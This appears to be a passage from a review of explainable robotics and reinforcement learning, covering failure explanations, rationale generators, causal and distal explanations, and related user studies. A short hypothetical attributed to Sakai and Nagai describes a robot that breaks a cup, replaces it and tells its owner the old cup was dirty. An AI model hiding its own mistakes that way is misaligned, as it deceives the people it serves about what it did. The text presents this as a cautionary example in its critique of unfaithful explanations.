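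LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, filled this gap with assumption checkers, which are extra nodes that monitor whether an action's conditions hold. They compared three versions of a robot that had to put a screw into a caddy, a tray for gearbox parts. The basic version reported only that it could not complete its task. The reactive version waited for an action to fail and then filled the template "I could not [subgoal] because I was not able to [action]". The proactive version reported a violated assumption before trying the action, and named the subgoal it would therefore not achieve.

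In an online study, 186 people each watched three videos, with a different version of the robot and a different failure in each. They then chose the cause of the failure from a list. The table gives the percentage who chose correctly.

| Actual cause | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone had moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
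| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The empty bin shows how a true explanation can mislead. The reactive robot said that it could not pick the screw because it could not detect it. Afterwards, 52% of participants believed that the bin contained screws the robot had failed to detect, compared with 5% of those given no reason. The explanation correctly named the action that had failed, but many participants took it to mean that the robot's vision was faulty. A worker who believed this would have checked the camera instead of fetching more screws.

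Average trust was 3.66 out of 7 for the basic robot, 4.08 for the reactive one and 4.47 for the proactive one. The proactive robot also noticed problems earlier and did not attempt actions that were likely to fail, which may account for some of its advantage. More importantly, LeMasurier and colleagues had inserted the checkers by hand, and the robot could explain an empty bin because somebody had foreseen that possibility.

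The wording also depends on the node names, which designers choose for their own use, not for users to read. Sentences such as "I could not pick screw" are understandable but ungrammatical, and one participant asked for better grammar. A language model could correct the grammar.

### Why this path and not that one

None of these templates explains why the robot did not do what the user expected. To explain that, a program has to work out which changes would have made the robot do so. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a program that searches a causal model of a behaviour tree for such changes. The researchers report that it answers correctly and in real time for a wide range of trees.

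*Why did I fail?* (2022) describes a similar search to explain failed actions. The program divides the range of each variable into intervals and starts from the combination of intervals in which the robot failed. It moves outwards through neighbouring combinations until it finds one where the model predicts a high enough probability of success. The program gives the difference between the two combinations as the explanation. In an invented example, a robot drops a cup from too high above the shelf and slightly too far to the left. If lowering its hand by one interval is enough for the model to predict success, the explanation includes only the height.

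Motion planners are harder to question because there are infinitely many alternatives to the trajectory they calculate, which is the exact sequence of positions that the robot's body or arm passes through. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues let the user specify the expected trajectory by setting a few waypoints. The program checks whether that trajectory is possible. If it is not, for example because the robot would hit something, the program finds a possible trajectory close to it and prompts the user to confirm that this is the one they meant. It then compares the user's trajectory with the robot's on the measure that the planner tries to minimize. If the robot's trajectory scores lower, the program gives that as the explanation. Otherwise, the planner missed a better solution, and the program reports that the planner would have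 needed a different starting guess to find it.

In one example, their simulated robot reached for a handle from the side, and an imagined user asked why it had not approached from the front. The requested trajectory involved a small collision behind the robot, so the program shifted that trajectory slightly and answered that the robot's had a lower cost. In the office, the receptionist might draw a line that goes through the gap but clips the table. The program would move the line clear of the table and report that this route has a cost of 18 points, compared with 15 for the robot's route.

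Sometimes a robot takes an unexpected route because its planner stopped too early. In another of the simulations, a robot reached a shelf by going round one side of a table when the user expected it to go round the other. The planner improves its solution for as long as it runs, and it had been given ten seconds. When the program reran it with more time, the planner found a route like the one the user expected after about 30 seconds. A language model that saw only the table and the route might have suggested an incorrect reason.

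The same researchers also explain why a planner finds no trajectory. Their program removes every combination of constraints, such as a speed limit, and solves the problem again each time. When a robot could not grasp a water tap, the program reported that the robot would succeed without the speed limit and with a target 15 centimetres away. If several combinations work, the program picks one with a formula that weighs the cost of the motion, the number of constraints kept and the distance from the target. People set the weights, so they partly decide in advance which explanation the user receives.

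Twenty-nine experienced roboticists rated examples of these explanations, and the median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for every type. Their median rating for how well their usual planners explain failures was 4. These ratings show that the experts liked the explanations, but don't show whether they understood the planners better. Three of the roboticists wanted to know why the expected route round the table took longer to find, which the explanation did not mention. Lay users would have more trouble, since one explanation refers to "the basin of attraction of an infeasible local minimum", and setting waypoints for a robot's joints is not a natural way to ask a question.

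Brandão and colleagues connect such questions to model reconciliation, an approach from research on task planning. It assumes that the user expected something else because their mental model of the problem differs from the robot's. The explanation should supply what the user's model lacks, so that the robot's plan makes sense to them.

Suppose the receptionist knows that a collision carries a penalty of 100 points but thinks that neither route is risky. In his model, the gap has a penalty of 8 points and the far end 14, so he thinks the robot made a mistake by choosing the far end. He doesn't know that the risk of collision is 10% in the gap and 1% at the far end. If he learns only about the risk in the gap, its penalty rises to 18 in his model, and he can see why the robot went the other way. Learning only about the risk at the far end would raise that route's penalty to 15 and make the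 robot's choice look even worse. A program that had both the robot's model and his could therefore choose to tell him only about the risk in the gap.

The receptionist's model is hard to obtain. Brandão and colleagues doubt that getting such a model is practical for motion planning, because it is hard to know which obstacles or limits of the robot's body a user has overlooked. In practice, a designer would have to guess what users believe, as the author of a hand-written explanation does.

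### Rules for what to mention

Designers can automate the selection without a model of the user. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that explains the decisions of an indoor navigation robot. The robot has a set of simple preferences, such as getting close to the target or staying away from obstacles. It scores every possible move from 0 to 10 on each preference and makes the move with the highest total. The paper's example has four preferences and four moves.

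| Preference | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Get away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Use well-travelled areas | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 |

The robot makes move 4, a long step forward. To decide what to mention, the program takes each preference's score for this move, subtracts that preference's average score for all four moves, and divides by the standard deviation. The result is 1.49 for getting close to the target but 0.71 for getting away from obstacles, because moves 2 and 3 also scored highly on that preference. The program leaves out any preference with a result between −0.75 and 0.75. It produces a sentence in which the robot says that it does not want to go somewhere it has been, but moves forward "because I want to get close to our target".

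This answer is readable, but it omits the robot's preference for getting away from obstacles. Without that preference, moves 3 and 4 would have tied at 12 points, and the robot would have chosen between them at random. A program with full access to the decision can therefore still give an incomplete reason if its rule for selecting what to mention is crude. The program can also compare the chosen move with one that the user names, using a similar cut-off.

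Korpan and colleagues generated explanations for almost 108,000 simulated decisions, taking about three milliseconds for each. They set the cut-offs and phrases after inspecting thousands of decisions, and call the match between numbers and phrases ad hoc. They had not yet tested the explanations with users.

*Verbal explanations by collaborating robot teams* (Singh, Baranwal and colleagues, 2020) applied the philosopher Grice's maxim that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Three robots moved objects around a table and announced what they would do. To avoid repetition, the program grouped up to four successive moves that shared a robot or an object, so five moves could become two announcements. People understood the robots better with this method than with the two alternatives tested. The program used templates to word the announcements, which described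 the plan but did not give reasons for it.

### Asking an expert for the model

Some robots have no decision model that a program can easily read, and some manufacturers may not want to give access to theirs. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) built a separate model for such cases in *Explainable Autonomy*. They worked on autonomous underwater vehicles, which send their operators little information because underwater communication is slow and unreliable.

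An expert watched videos of missions and explained aloud why the vehicle behaved as it did. The researchers turned these comments into a decision tree that links each behaviour to its possible reasons, with broad reasons at the top and details further down. When an operator asks a question, the program compares the tree with the status and history of the mission and gives each possible reason a high, medium or low confidence. It then words the answer with templates, which the researchers chose because customers in the military and the energy industry wanted predictable wording.

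For example, an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. It may be surfacing for a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth, and the program reports both reasons with medium confidence. When the vehicle reaches the survey area, the operator asks again, and the program gives the GPS fix as the reason with high confidence.

The study compared three kinds of explanation, each with a group of seven people who worked with software for underwater vehicles. Participants watched videos of three missions and rated how much the explanations had helped them understand the vehicle. Several brief reasons scored 5.86 out of 7, significantly higher than several detailed reasons (5.31) or a single detailed reason (5.00). People who received a single reason saw the program change its answer in one of the missions, which may have confused them. The participants already knew a great deal about underwater vehicles,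 so newcomers might need more detail. The study did not test whether the participants' understanding had improved.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues point out that the method works with any control software, including a neural network, because the expert only needs to watch the vehicle. But it loses the main advantage of reading a decision model. The scout's confidence is a number the robot used to decide, whereas the underwater program's confidence is about an expert's list of likely reasons. If the vehicle spirals up because of a fault that isn't on the list, the program can still only choose from the list, and it may give a wrong reason with high confidence.

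## Training a generator on explanations written by people

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues asked an expert to explain an underwater vehicle's behaviour aloud, then turned the comments into a decision tree by hand. A neural network can replace that second step. Researchers collect many examples of an action paired with a person's explanation of it, and train the network to produce similar sentences for actions that nobody has explained. They don't have to write templates or give the network a readable decision model, so the method also works for a robot with a learned policy.

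Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, treated generating explanations as a translation problem. A translation program learns from texts in two languages. Here, one language is English and the other is the machine's record of its situation and action, written as a string of symbols. The researchers used an encoder-decoder, a pair of neural networks then common in machine translation. The encoder reads the symbols in order and condenses them into a list of numbers. The decoder starts from those numbers and produces one word at a time, based partly on the words it has already produced. A component called attention lets it give more weight to the symbols that matter most for the next word. During training, a program compares each predicted word with the word in the example and adjusts both networks to make the example's word more likely.

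A network trained on explanations written by people learns what people tend to say in a given situation. Those explanations may or may not give the reason for the robot's action.

### Explaining Frogger aloud

In the arcade game Frogger, a frog has to get from the bottom of the screen to the top, first between moving cars and then across a river on floating logs. Ehsan and colleagues chose the game partly because programs learn to play it differently from people, and a lay user would not understand the details of how the programs decide.

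In the 2017 work, 12 people played the game and explained each move, which gave 225 explained moves in total. The researchers turned these explanations into a grammar, a set of rules for which sentences suit which moves, and used it to write the network's training text. They tested the network on moves it had not seen, and counted a sentence as correct if it matched the rule for that move. The network was correct for 69% to 80% of moves, depending on how crowded the map was. Always choosing the most common rule would have been correct for 17% to 20%. The network had learned the rules well, but the rules describe what people said about their own moves, so the test did not measure whether the sentences would be true of a game-playing program.

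The researchers also asked 53 people to imagine living inside a protective dome while robots fetched their food. Participants watched three robots that behaved identically. One gave rationales, one announced its next action, and one displayed the numerical values of its options. People were significantly more satisfied with the rationales than with either alternative. One participant said that the robot that gave rationales "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

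Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the grammar with the players' own words. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds and turned on a microphone so that the player could explain the move. Software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the text immediately or in a review after the game. Sixty people produced more than 2,000 explained moves. The researchers did not edit the text, and some transcription errors seem to have reached the network. One of its sentences contains the phrase "make sure that the laws are aligned", where a player would have said "logs".

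The researchers trained two versions of the generator. The focused-view generator received only the 7 × 7 block of squares around the frog. The complete-view generator received the whole board, with about 20% of the squares replaced by dummy values so that the network would not rely on coincidences. The table paraphrases both generators' explanations of the same two moves.

| Move | Focused view | Complete view |
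|---|---|---|
| Right | There were cars to the left and in front | A more central position leaves more time to react to a car from either side |
| Left | To jump onto the next log | The logs at the top will not arrive in time, and the frog may have to jump if its own log drifts to the right |

For the move to the left, the focused-view sentence has 13 words and the complete-view sentence has 37. The complete-view sentence also draws on more information than a game-playing program needs. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a program could learn to play well from a limited window around the frog, and they gave the focused-view generator the same window. The complete-view generator could therefore explain a move by referring to a log outside that window, which such a program would not have used.

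### How people rated the rationales

In the first of two user studies, 128 people each watched videos of five moves. Each move came with three rationales: the network's, a human explanation that three researchers had agreed was the best for that move, and a human explanation picked at random from the whole collection. Half the participants saw focused-view rationales and half saw complete-view ones. They rated every rationale on a five-point scale for whether it gave them confidence in the frog's ability, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it.

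The network's rationales scored significantly higher than the random ones on all four qualities, and significantly lower than the best human ones. The random rationales were easy to beat because many of them described a different situation. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that the network's text was not nonsense. The gap between the network and the best human text was smaller for the complete view, but this was partly because people rated the same human text lower when it appeared beside complete-view rationales. They were probably rating the three texts against each other.

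Another 65 people compared the two generators directly. The tallies add up to 63.

| Question | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had done something unexpected? | 18 | 45 |

People who preferred the complete view liked its detail and the impression it gave of planning ahead. One participant put up with less readable sentences because "the details made up for it". Some of those who chose the focused view thought that looking at one step at a time would make a mistake easier to find.

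Neither study could have shown whether the rationales were faithful, because human players made the moves in the videos and there was no program's decision for the rationales to describe. Participants judged how well each sentence suited what they saw on the screen, so both studies measured plausibility.

### A good reason or the real one

Ehsan and colleagues state in both papers that a rationale need not reveal how the agent decided, and that they gave up some accuracy to make explanations quick and easy to understand. They suggest adding other kinds of explanation where users need something deeper. In 2019 they also replaced the term "rationalization" with "rationale", partly because the older word suggests making excuses.

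They defend the method by arguing that people explain themselves in much the same way. Someone asked about a decision may have no conscious access to the reason and may make up a plausible one on the spot. Listeners still accept it as some insight into that person's mind. There is good evidence for the first half of this argument. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wenshuo Wang, 2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed.

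An explanation that sounds right is less likely to be true when it comes from a machine. Listeners can reasonably assume that another person's mind works much like their own, so a person's reason that sounds right to them has a fair chance of being close to the truth. They can't assume this about a program that learned Frogger by trial and error, and the researchers picked the game knowing that programs don't learn it as people do.

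There is also a simple argument that such a generator cannot be reliably faithful. Its sentence depends only on the situation and the action. Suppose one program moves the frog right to avoid a car, and another has learned to move right on that square whatever the traffic. When a car is coming, both move right, and the generator produces the same sentence for both. If that sentence gives the car as the reason, it is true of the first program and false of the second. Ehsan and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method works with any type of agent, but it does so because it uses no information about how the agent decides.

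In the office, an engineer could train this kind of generator by asking colleagues to push parcels around on a trolley and explain their routes. Most of them would say they went round the table to avoid disturbing someone. The generator would then produce the same explanation for the receptionist, that the robot went round to avoid disturbing the person having lunch, even if it did so because its learned policy avoids shiny floors.

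Whether this is harmful depends on what the listener wants to know. Sakai and Nagai imagine a robot that solves a difficult mathematics problem with a complex formula, then explains the answer with a figure. The user learns why the answer is right but not how the robot found it. A Frogger rationale can help a beginner in the same way, because the cars are there and moving away from them is sensible. In Sakai and Nagai's other example, a robot breaks a cup, buys a new one and tells its owner that the old cup was dirty. This owner wanted to know what the robot had done, and most people would be furious to learn the truth.

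Two of the three questions in the preference study, about mistakes and unexpected behaviour, put participants in the position of the cup's owner. One participant wanted detailed rationales after a mistake because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". But the generated rationale does not record any reasoning, and someone who relied on it to repair a robot could spend a long time on the wrong part. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) warns that unfaithful explanations can lead to unintentional deception, and suggests that some form of fact-checking may be needed to ensure rationales are true.

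In the 2017 paper, Ehsan and colleagues proposed adding more and more errors to rationales to find out when users lose confidence. The experiment would be useful, but a good result would be hard to interpret. If people stayed confident while half the rationales were wrong, the method would build rapport despite its errors, but using it to explain a robot would be dangerous.

Replacing the rationales with true figures from the program would not remove the danger. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a comparison of robots that behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One displayed its Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward from each action. The figures were real, and the researchers showed them in good faith. Participants found this robot the hardest to understand but thought it more intelligent, and people with and without a background in AI made this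 mistake.

Wang, writing about language models that explain human decisions, makes a sensible suggestion for such disputes, which is that researchers should credit a system with the strongest claim their evidence supports. If a program that sees only the final choice could produce equally convincing text, then convincing text shows that a system can generate rationales, not that it can explain decisions. The Frogger generator is such a program. Some later researchers looked for stronger evidence. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, reports that the values behind its explanations differed from the agent's own by an average of 3.13% in nine test runs.

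### Learning to name the cause of a failure

Das and colleagues adapted the Frogger network to a robot that had to explain its failures to people. Because lay people can't tell similar-looking failures apart, the researchers wrote the training sentences themselves, for failures whose causes they knew.

Each sentence about a failure contained its cause and the robot's history, the combination the researchers had judged best in their scripted study of 70 people. That study had only 13 to 15 people in each of its five groups. Participants had to name the cause of each failure and choose the remedy. The researchers measured improvement at both tasks with the F1 score, which falls when someone misses cases of a fault or sees the fault where it isn't.

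Explanations that gave the cause and explanations that gave the history each improved people's choice of remedy significantly more than no explanation did. The researchers also separated faults that are visible in the scene from faults inside the robot, which a user can't see. For both types of fault, people were better at naming the cause when the explanation gave both cause and history than when they had no explanation. For the hidden faults, this version also helped them choose the remedy.

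The network's input was a description of the robot at one moment. It included the names of nearby objects, the robot's speed, its distance from its target object, the distance from that object to its neighbours, and whether each of the robot's actions was running, completed or failed. The network then generated a sentence word by word, without a template.

Das and colleagues simulated 60 failures in a kitchen and 12 in an office. In each one, the robot kept trying for ten time steps, so the 72 failures gave 720 examples of an error paired with its explanation. The other 1,380 examples paired normal operation with phrases such as "robot moving to dining table". They trained ten models, each on 48 of the kitchen failures, and tested all of them on the office, which the models had not seen in training.

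On average, the models produced exactly the right sentence in 81.81% of cases. The test was strict, since a single different word counted as an error, but the test cases were fairly similar to the training data. The robot had the same task in both rooms, and each object in the office corresponded to one in the kitchen. The 12 office failures also included only two examples of each cause. Some errors would have badly misled a user. When the robot's controller had a fault, the network sometimes generated an explanation that an object was too far away, and the user would then have moved the object instead of attending to the robot.

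### Was the generator as good as the script?

Das and colleagues then ran a second study with 41 people, again after excluding those who made no mistakes without help. Participants first diagnosed failures in the kitchen without an explanation, then diagnosed the 12 office failures with scripted explanations, generated explanations or none. Each group had 12 to 15 people.

People who read the generated explanations improved significantly more at naming the cause than people who read none. Scripted and generated explanations did not differ significantly on this task (*p* = 0.97), and the researchers concluded that they were equally effective. Scripted explanations also helped people choose a remedy significantly more than no explanation did (*p* = 0.038), but the effect of generated ones fell just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.060). The two kinds of explanation again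 did not differ significantly from each other on this task.

A *p*-value of 0.97 means that if the explanations were equally good, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur 97% of the time. A small study can easily produce such a value even when there is a real difference, so it isn't strong evidence that the explanations were equally good.

In the published statistics for naming the cause, generated explanations did better than none by 4.2 standard errors, a standard error being the typical amount by which chance shifts a difference between groups of this size. Scripted and generated explanations differed by only 0.2 standard errors. But the 95% margin of error is about two standard errors in either direction, nearly half of 4.2, so the generated explanations could have been only about half as beneficial as the scripted ones and still have produced this result.

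To establish equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. With a tolerance of half a standard deviation, Das and colleagues would have needed about 70 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

The two groups also read mostly the same text, a problem that more participants would not have solved. Whenever the generator was right, its sentence matched the scripted one word for word, and at the average accuracy of 82%, only about two of the 12 sentences would have been wrong. The study therefore mainly tested whether a few errors do noticeable harm, and could show little about whether people find a network's wording as clear as a person's.

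There may have been even fewer errors than that. Das and colleagues chose the best of their ten models by its performance in the office, then showed participants its explanations of the same office failures. They do not report that model's accuracy. If each of the ten models had an 82% chance of explaining any given failure correctly, a single model would get all 12 right with a probability of 0.82¹² ≈ 9%, and at least one of the ten would do so with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.09)¹⁰ ≈ 61%. The real figure for the ten would be lower, because the models shared most of their training data and would tend to make the same mistakes. But choosing a model this way favours one that happened to do well on those 12 failures, and it might do worse in another office. The researchers could have avoided this by using their kitchen data to choose the model, or by simulating new office failures for the participants.

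The network was also trained on explanations of only six causes of failure. Das and colleagues left unknown errors for future work, so they did not test what it would produce if, for example, a wet carton slipped out of the robot's hand. It would probably have given an explanation based on one of the six causes. A person writing explanations in advance cannot foresee everything either, but can include "I don't know what went wrong" in the script. The network could have learned such a sentence only if it had been in the training data.

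Comparing the generator with "hand-written" explanations is also slightly misleading, because people wrote the explanations in both cases. The researchers had chosen the causes, decided which information to include and composed the sentences before training began. The network learned to recognise which cause was present and reproduce the matching sentence. This is still useful, since a script doesn't identify the cause. But a program that classified failures into six types and then filled in a template could have done the same without risking garbled grammar.

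### What replaced these networks

*Why did I fail?* points out that using this approach for a task such as stacking cubes would need far more annotated examples than Das and colleagues had used, because there are so many ways to misplace a cube. It proposes a method that needs only a record of whether each attempt succeeded, which a simulator can supply automatically. Trained on 20,000 simulated attempts, the method learned to explain failures at stacking cubes, but people still had to choose the variables, such as the height from which the robot drops the cube.

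Das and Chernova, two of the three researchers who had built the failure generator, reached a similar conclusion within months. In *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (2021), they wrote that their earlier method and the Frogger generator did not generalise, because people had to annotate every relevant situation in advance. Their new program analysed an image from the robot's camera, listed how the objects in it were related, and ranked these relations by how well they accounted for the failure. It could explain that a credit card was underneath a newspaper, whereas the old generator could report only that the card was hidden. In a study with 90 people, the new explanations were significantly better at helping users identify failures and assist the robot. The program had learned to find and select more of the content of its explanations, which it worded with a template.

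Large language models then removed the need to train a network to write sentences. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, had a program summarise what a robot had seen, heard and done, and asked a language model to explain the failure from the summary. Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub (2026), in *KITE*, gave a few key frames from a video of the robot, with simple diagrams of where the objects were, to a model that can also process images. These models write fluently and can describe failures that nobody has annotated, but they still have trouble finding the cause. In multiple-choice questions about videos of real robots, KITE identified the type of failure 43% of the time, and 58% after extra training on examples of failures. The underlying model was small and no longer new, and real videos are much harder to interpret than the exact distances that Das and colleagues' network received from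 a simulator.

Some robots now run on models that write out their reasoning as they act. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) asks whether this text reflects how the robot decided, a question critics also asked about the Frogger rationales.

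## Explaining a policy the robot learned by trial and error

Most learned policies produce actions without any accompanying text. Suppose the engineer trains a network to steer the delivery robot, using the planner's penalties of one point per second and 100 per collision. After enough practice, the network may estimate the same totals as the planner, 18 points for the gap and 15 for the far end. The planner could also save the parts of each total, such as 14 points for time and 1 for the risk of a collision. The network learned only the totals, so the engineer can't tell whether its 15 points reflect that combination or, for example, five seconds of travel with a 10% chance of hitting a chair.

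*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same loss of information in a robot that received penalties near a staircase. After training, the robot assigns a low value to the route past the stairs but has no record that the stairs were the reason. Some learned policies contain even less information, because the network outputs an action without estimating any values.

The purpose of an action also lies in what comes after it. A robot may back away from the receptionist because it needs room to turn, not because of anything in the camera image at that moment. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview of the field, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) point out that methods designed for single decisions, such as classifying a photograph, miss this. Those methods can identify the features that influenced an action, but they don't show how the action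 serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences.

A common display of this kind is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. If the map highlights a chair as the robot turns, the robot may be avoiding the chair or using it as a landmark. Reward bars instead show the parts that make up the total reward estimate. To produce them, the engineer has the network learn a separate estimate for each kind of reward. The bars might show 8 points for time and 10 for collisions if the robot goes through the gap, compared with 14 for time and 1 for collisions if it goes round the far end.

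Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested both displays on 124 non-experts who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither on understanding how the agent made its decisions. With about 30 people in each group, the study can't show that either display is useless alone. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that one will be enough, because the map leaves out the purpose of the action and the bars don't show what the agent responded to in the scene.

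Baier and colleagues list further open problems. A policy or its objective may be too complex to communicate. People are also readier to attribute intentions to a system that acts over time, so an explanation may have to refer to the agent's intentions and beliefs. A planner already has a goal and a POMDP has a belief, but for a learned policy somebody has to construct an equivalent. Researchers in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics also tend to keep to their own methods, although Baier and colleagues see no reason in principle why these would not work in the other areas. For example, very little work has adapted model reconciliation to learned policies.

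### Turning a log into a rule

One way to make up for the missing record is to watch what the robot does and summarise it. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a program that does this for programmed and learned policies. A programmer marks the important functions and variables in the robot's software, and the program logs them while the robot runs. The programmer also writes predicates, which are statements that are either true or false of a situation, and a phrase to describe each one. When a user asks, "When do you do this?", the program collects the logged situations in which the robot did it and evaluates every predicate in each. It then looks for the shortest combination of predicates that is true in those situations and false in the others, and puts the matching phrases into a template.

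Suppose the engineer writes three predicates for the office robot: P, "someone is at the table"; S, "the floor is shiny"; and C, "I am carrying a parcel". They have 2³ = 8 combinations. In the log, the robot goes round the far end in only two of them, when all three predicates are true and when S and C are true but P is false. The program writes this down as a logical formula and shortens it:

(P and S and C) or (not P and S and C) = S and C

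The two cases differ only in whether someone is at the table, so that predicate doesn't affect the robot's route and the explanation omits it. The robot answers, "I go round the far end when the floor is shiny and I am carrying a parcel."

This is an achievement, because the program has found a habit that the engineer never intended. But it could do so only because she had written a predicate for shiny floors. Suppose she had not, and that during the week of the log the cleaners polished the floor just before lunch, so that it was shiny only when someone was at the table. The shortest rule that fits the log would then be "when someone is at the table and I am carrying a parcel". This rule gives the wrong cause, and the receptionist would again believe that the robot makes way for people.

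Adding more predicates reduces this risk but makes the search harder, since 20 predicates have more than a million combinations. The rule also describes when the robot takes an action, but not the action's purpose. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that Hayes and Shah evaluated their program by comparing its descriptions with experts' descriptions. This comparison can show that the program finds what an expert would mention, but to learn whether the descriptions help lay users, researchers have to ask lay users to use them in a task.

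### Adding the purpose of an action

To explain what an action is for, a program needs information about the action's effects. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) provide this information in a causal graph that a person draws. Each point in the graph is a variable, and each arrow shows that one variable influences another when the agent takes a certain action. The researchers used a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies and attack each other. Their version has four actions and nine variables, such as the number of workers, supply depots, barracks and soldiers. The graph ends in the variables that bring rewards, the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

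The graph shows which variables matter but not how much. While the agent learns to play, the program records each situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. It uses these records to fit an equation for each action's effect on each variable. When the agent builds a supply depot, for example, the program updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

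To answer a why-question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. It includes only the beginning and end of the chain in its answer, because a complete chain could overwhelm the user. For a question about an alternative, it uses the equations to work out the conditions under which the other action would have been best, and includes only the differences from the actual conditions. In the paper's example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. The agent has one depot, and the simulated alternative has three. A template turns this into an explanation that the agent built the depot to have more depots, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

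Madumal and colleagues had 120 participants watch agents play, receive explanations and predict what an agent would do next. They report that participants given causal explanations predicted better and were more satisfied than those given other kinds, but that the effect on trust was not significant.

Somebody still has to draw the causal graph. Madumal and colleagues argue that stating which way the causes run is much easier than learning a full model of the environment, and that the data can be used to check the graph. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, object that nobody can supply such a graph in advance for a large domain. Both have a point, since an engineer could draw the office robot's nine variables in an afternoon but would struggle to do the same for a robot that cooks, cleans and lets the dog out.

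A worse problem is that the equations predict what happens in the world after an action but don't include the policy. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that such a model shows why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. Rationales have the same weakness, although this program uses data about consequences instead of a collection of human remarks. If the office robot takes the far end because of a shiny floor, the explanation from its causal model will still be the lower risk of collision. The risk is in fact lower there, but the robot would have gone that way even if it weren't.

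### Imitating the policy, and looking one action ahead

That paper's remedy is to train a decision tree to imitate the agent, using records of what the agent did in each situation. The tree is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the policy, and its branches contain conditions such as "fewer than five soldiers". The researchers kept it very small, with no more end points than the agent has actions. Even so, it predicted the agent's next action 97% of the time in StarCraft II. In a simulated walking task with 14 variables, its accuracy was only 68%, so in about a third of cases the tree would have explained a choice the agent didn't make.

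The researchers also collected 240 explanations from 30 people to see what people include when they explain an agent themselves, and labelled the ideas in them. The agent's future actions were the third most common idea, after its present actions and features of the situation. People tended to explain that the agent was building a barracks so that it could train soldiers. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict the later action that the present one makes possible, which they call the distal action. An explanation now combines a condition from the tree, the distal action and the goal from the causal graph. For instance, the agent trains a soldier because it has fewer soldiers than the best number, so that it can attack, with the goal of destroying the enemy.

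The program gives a condition from the tree as a reason only if the condition also appears in the causal chain for the action. This makes explanations tidier, but it would be a mistake for the office robot. The tree might well show that the robot turns away from shiny floors. A sensible engineer would not have drawn an arrow from shininess to collisions, so the program would discard the true reason as causally irrelevant. The filter works only when the agent has learned to respond to the right things, because otherwise it hides the problem.

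Ninety people tried these explanations in three scenarios made with the game's graphics. Each person saw every scenario and every kind of explanation once, in varying combinations, and made four predictions in each scenario. In the first two scenarios, they predicted what the agent would do. In the third, they worked with the agent and had to choose the action that would help it most. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

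| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an enemy base | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The paper gives two figures for one cell. In the first two scenarios, people chose among three actions or "I don't know", so the 38% is little better than guessing.

Distal explanations were significantly better than none in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal ones only in the third. Causal explanations did less well than the earlier study might suggest. They were significantly better than no explanation only in the first scenario, in a test that compared the proportions of correct answers (*p* = 0.019). When the researchers instead compared people's scores, to account for each person giving four answers, the difference was just short of significant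 (*p* = 0.056). The large gain in the joint task makes sense, because someone who has to help an agent needs to know what it will do next. Distal explanations would suit a robot that hands tools to a mechanic, for example.

Later researchers have also tried giving people the causal model itself. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes a browser interface for another strategy game, in which users move a slider through time and inspect a small causal model for each moment. The researchers recruited eight experts, who averaged more than 1,000 hours of play in games of this type. Such experts are well placed to judge whether a causal model is sensible, but a non-expert, such as a receptionist, would probably still want the explanation in a sentence.

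### Recovering what the rewards were for

Experiential explanations preserve some of the information that training normally throws away. The engineer first sorts the rewards by source, for example the goal and the stairs. Alongside the policy, she trains an extra network for each source, called an influence predictor. All the networks learn from the same experience, but each predictor receives only the rewards from its own source, and receives penalties as positive numbers. For a source *c*, its estimate *U* for taking action *a* in situation *s* should satisfy

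*U*(*s*, *a*) = |*r*| + γ × the largest *U* available in the next situation

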